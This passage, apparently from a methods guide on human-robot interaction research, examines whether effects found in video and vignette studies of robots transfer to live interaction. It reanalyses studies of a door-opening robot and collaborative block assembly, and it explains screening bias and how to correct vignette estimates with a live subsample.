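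In the online study, 385 people each watched four videos in random order. The robot waited silently in one, turned its head towards the person in another, asked "Excuse me, can you open the door for me?" in a third, and both turned its head and asked in the fourth. Viewers rated the robot's social intelligence. The person in each video helped the robot, and viewers also rated, on a five-point scale, how closely that response matched what they would have done. The live study used only two of the behaviours, with 13 people for each.

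| Robot's behaviour | Social intelligence, online | Would respond the same way, online | Social intelligence, live | Opened the door, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits silently | 3.15 | 3.37 | 3.43 | 1 of 13 |
| Looks at the person | 3.60 | 3.70 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Asks for help | 3.61 | 4.28 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Looks and asks | 3.83 | 4.38 | 3.95 | 11 of 13 |

The replication supports a claim about the direction of the effect. In both media, people rated the robot as more socially intelligent when it looked at them and asked for help. At the real door, they were also far more likely to help it, and the difference was clear even with 26 people (p < 0.001). That difference is unsurprising, because the silent robot gave no sign that it wanted anything.

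The evidence about the size of the effect is much weaker. The gap in social intelligence was similar in the two settings, at 0.68 points online and 0.52 live, but the live estimate is imprecise. With two groups of 13, the live study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 1.1 standard deviations. The 95% interval for the live gap runs from about zero to 1.05, so the live effect could be negligible or about 50% larger than the online one.

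Hauser and colleagues also conclude that the online study correctly predicted how many people the live study would need, but it underestimated the number. They had calculated that 22 people would give 95% power, using an effect measured by showing every video to the same viewers. That design removes stable differences between people, which makes the effect look larger relative to the remaining variation. A live study with separate groups does not remove those differences. The online averages and standard deviations give an effect of about 0.93 standard deviations, which would require roughly 62 people for 95% power. With 26 people, the live study had only about a 60% chance of finding a significant difference in ratings, so its result (p = 0.047) was somewhat lucky.

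The level of helping probably did not transfer. Viewers of the silent robot leaned slightly towards saying they would have helped, but only one person in 13 who met it in real life did. The video had shown viewers somebody opening the door, so they knew what the robot needed.

Neither study measured trust. The live participants were aged 18 to 28, while the video viewers were as old as 75. The live study also compared the two behaviours that were easiest to tell apart. Hauser and colleagues calculated that distinguishing the robot that only looked from the one that only asked would have taken 6,902 people, so the replication cannot show whether videos rank similar designs correctly.

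Other effects have also failed to transfer to real interaction. In *A Robot by Any Other Frame* (2020), the way researchers described a robot and the way it behaved affected how much of a mind people thought it had in experiments with pictures and video, but neither effect replicated with the real robot. The paper suggests that people who meet a robot may attend to different things or, as with the chatbot's name, have more evidence to judge it by.

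### Assembling blocks in a laboratory and a browser

Hümmer, Riedelbauch and Henrich (2024), in *Comparing the Consistency of User Studies Conducted in Simulations and Laboratory Settings*, compared people's behavior in the two settings rather than their stated responses. They randomly assigned 29 people to build block structures with a robot, either at a real workbench or in a browser. Dragging a block with a mouse is quicker than carrying one, so a traffic light showed participants when they could pick up the next block. The researchers adjusted the delay so that people worked at the same speed relative to the robot in both settings.

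The study recorded each person's block placements, in order, as a string of letters. It compared the strings by counting the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into another, then grouped similar strings into strategies. In the first task, people built a structure with a front and a rear part.

| Strategy | Laboratory | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Front part first | 7 | 4 |
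| Rear part first | 4 | 6 |
| Alternating between the two | 2 | 6 |

In the second task, 26 of the 29 people built layer by layer, so there was little variation for the settings to affect. Hümmer and colleagues found no strategy unique to one setting and no significant differences in perceived safety or workload. They consider this strong evidence that people use the same strategies in both settings.

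The counts do not support such a firm conclusion. In the first task, 54% of the laboratory group started with the front part, compared with 25% of the simulation group. A test on the whole table gives p ≈ 0.23, so the difference could easily be chance, but the 95% interval for the 29-point gap runs from about −6 to 56 points, so a large difference is also possible. The published counts are also slightly inconsistent, since they imply 16 people in the simulation for the first task and 15 for the second.

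Hümmer and colleagues explain that they did not run an equivalence test because they knew of no sound way to choose the margin. Since they want to use the data to simulate human workers, they could base the margin on how far the share of people using each strategy would have to change before the simulated completion times became misleading. If that margin were 20 percentage points, showing equivalence for one strategy would take about 100 people per setting.

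The study is a useful model for matching a task across media, but it provides little evidence about trust. Participants risked nothing by choosing one building order over another, and the study did not compare two versions of the robot.

### Cheaper designs and how they fail

Vignettes, like videos, can narrow ten robot designs to two or three for live testing. This fails if they eliminate the design that would have done best live. If vignette rankings had no relation to live ones, the top two of ten would include the best design only 20% of the time. The museum could also include in the live test one design that readers ranked near the bottom. If it does as well as the favourites, the screening did not work.

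Screening also exaggerates the winner's lead. Patra and Jha note that effects chosen because they stand out tend to be overestimated. Suppose ten robots are equally good and each average rating has a standard error of two points. The highest of the ten averages will be about three points too high by chance. The museum should therefore plan its live test to detect a smaller difference than the vignettes showed.

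A museum that can run only 40 live sessions could film them and show each recording to ten viewers, extending the method Tsoi and colleagues used to pair viewers with participants. It could stop each film just before the person decides whether to follow, ask viewers what they would do, and compare their answers with what the person did. This design has the usual limits of recorded video, and the 400 answers would not be independent because ten viewers watch each session. If the session accounts for 10% of the variation in answers, the 400 answers provide about as much information as 400 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.10) ≈ 210 independent ones.

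**Correcting vignettes with a live subsample.** Suppose 900 people only read the vignette, and another 100, chosen at random from the same pool, read it and then take part in the drill. Of the 900, 80% say they would follow. Of the 100, 78% say so and 55% do. The simplest correction adds the gap between deeds and words to the larger sample's answer:

corrected estimate = 80 + (55 − 78) = 57%

This correction removes the vignette's bias, but it may not improve precision. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, analyse this kind of correction for AI models' predictions, and the same arithmetic applies to people's predictions about themselves. When the large sample is much bigger than the live one, the best version reduces the number of live observations needed by a proportion roughly equal to the square of the correlation between prediction and outcome.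 With a correlation of 0.9, the museum would need 81% fewer live sessions. With 0.35, the correlation between trust in health advice and following it in Kopka and colleagues' study, it would need about 12% fewer.

At such a low correlation, the simple correction is actually less precise than ignoring the vignettes and using the 55%. The better version gives the vignettes less weight, in this case about 0.4:

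corrected estimate = 55 + 0.4 × (80 − 78) ≈ 56%

The method fails if the live subsample consists of volunteers who like robots, or if answering the vignette changes what people do in the drill. The correction also applies only to the robot that people met, so each new design needs its own live subsample.

### Reading a published study

These questions help to judge how far a published result applies to live interaction:

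- Did people read about the system, watch it or use it, and how many used it?
- Did the study record the behaviour that matters, or only ratings and intentions?
- If it claims that a feature's effect transfers, did it test at least two versions of the feature in both media?
- Did similar people do the same task in each medium?
- If it claims that the effects differ, did it test the difference between them, or only find that one was significant and the other was not?
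- If it claims that there is no difference, did it set a margin in advance, and does the 90% interval lie inside it?
- Did the live test include only the designs or comparisons that had looked best online?

A report of the museum's original vignette study could then read: "Two hundred people read about a guide robot. Of those told that it explains its route, 70% said they would follow it, compared with 50% of those told that it is silent (95% interval for the difference: 7 to 33 points). The study did not test whether people would follow either robot in a real building."
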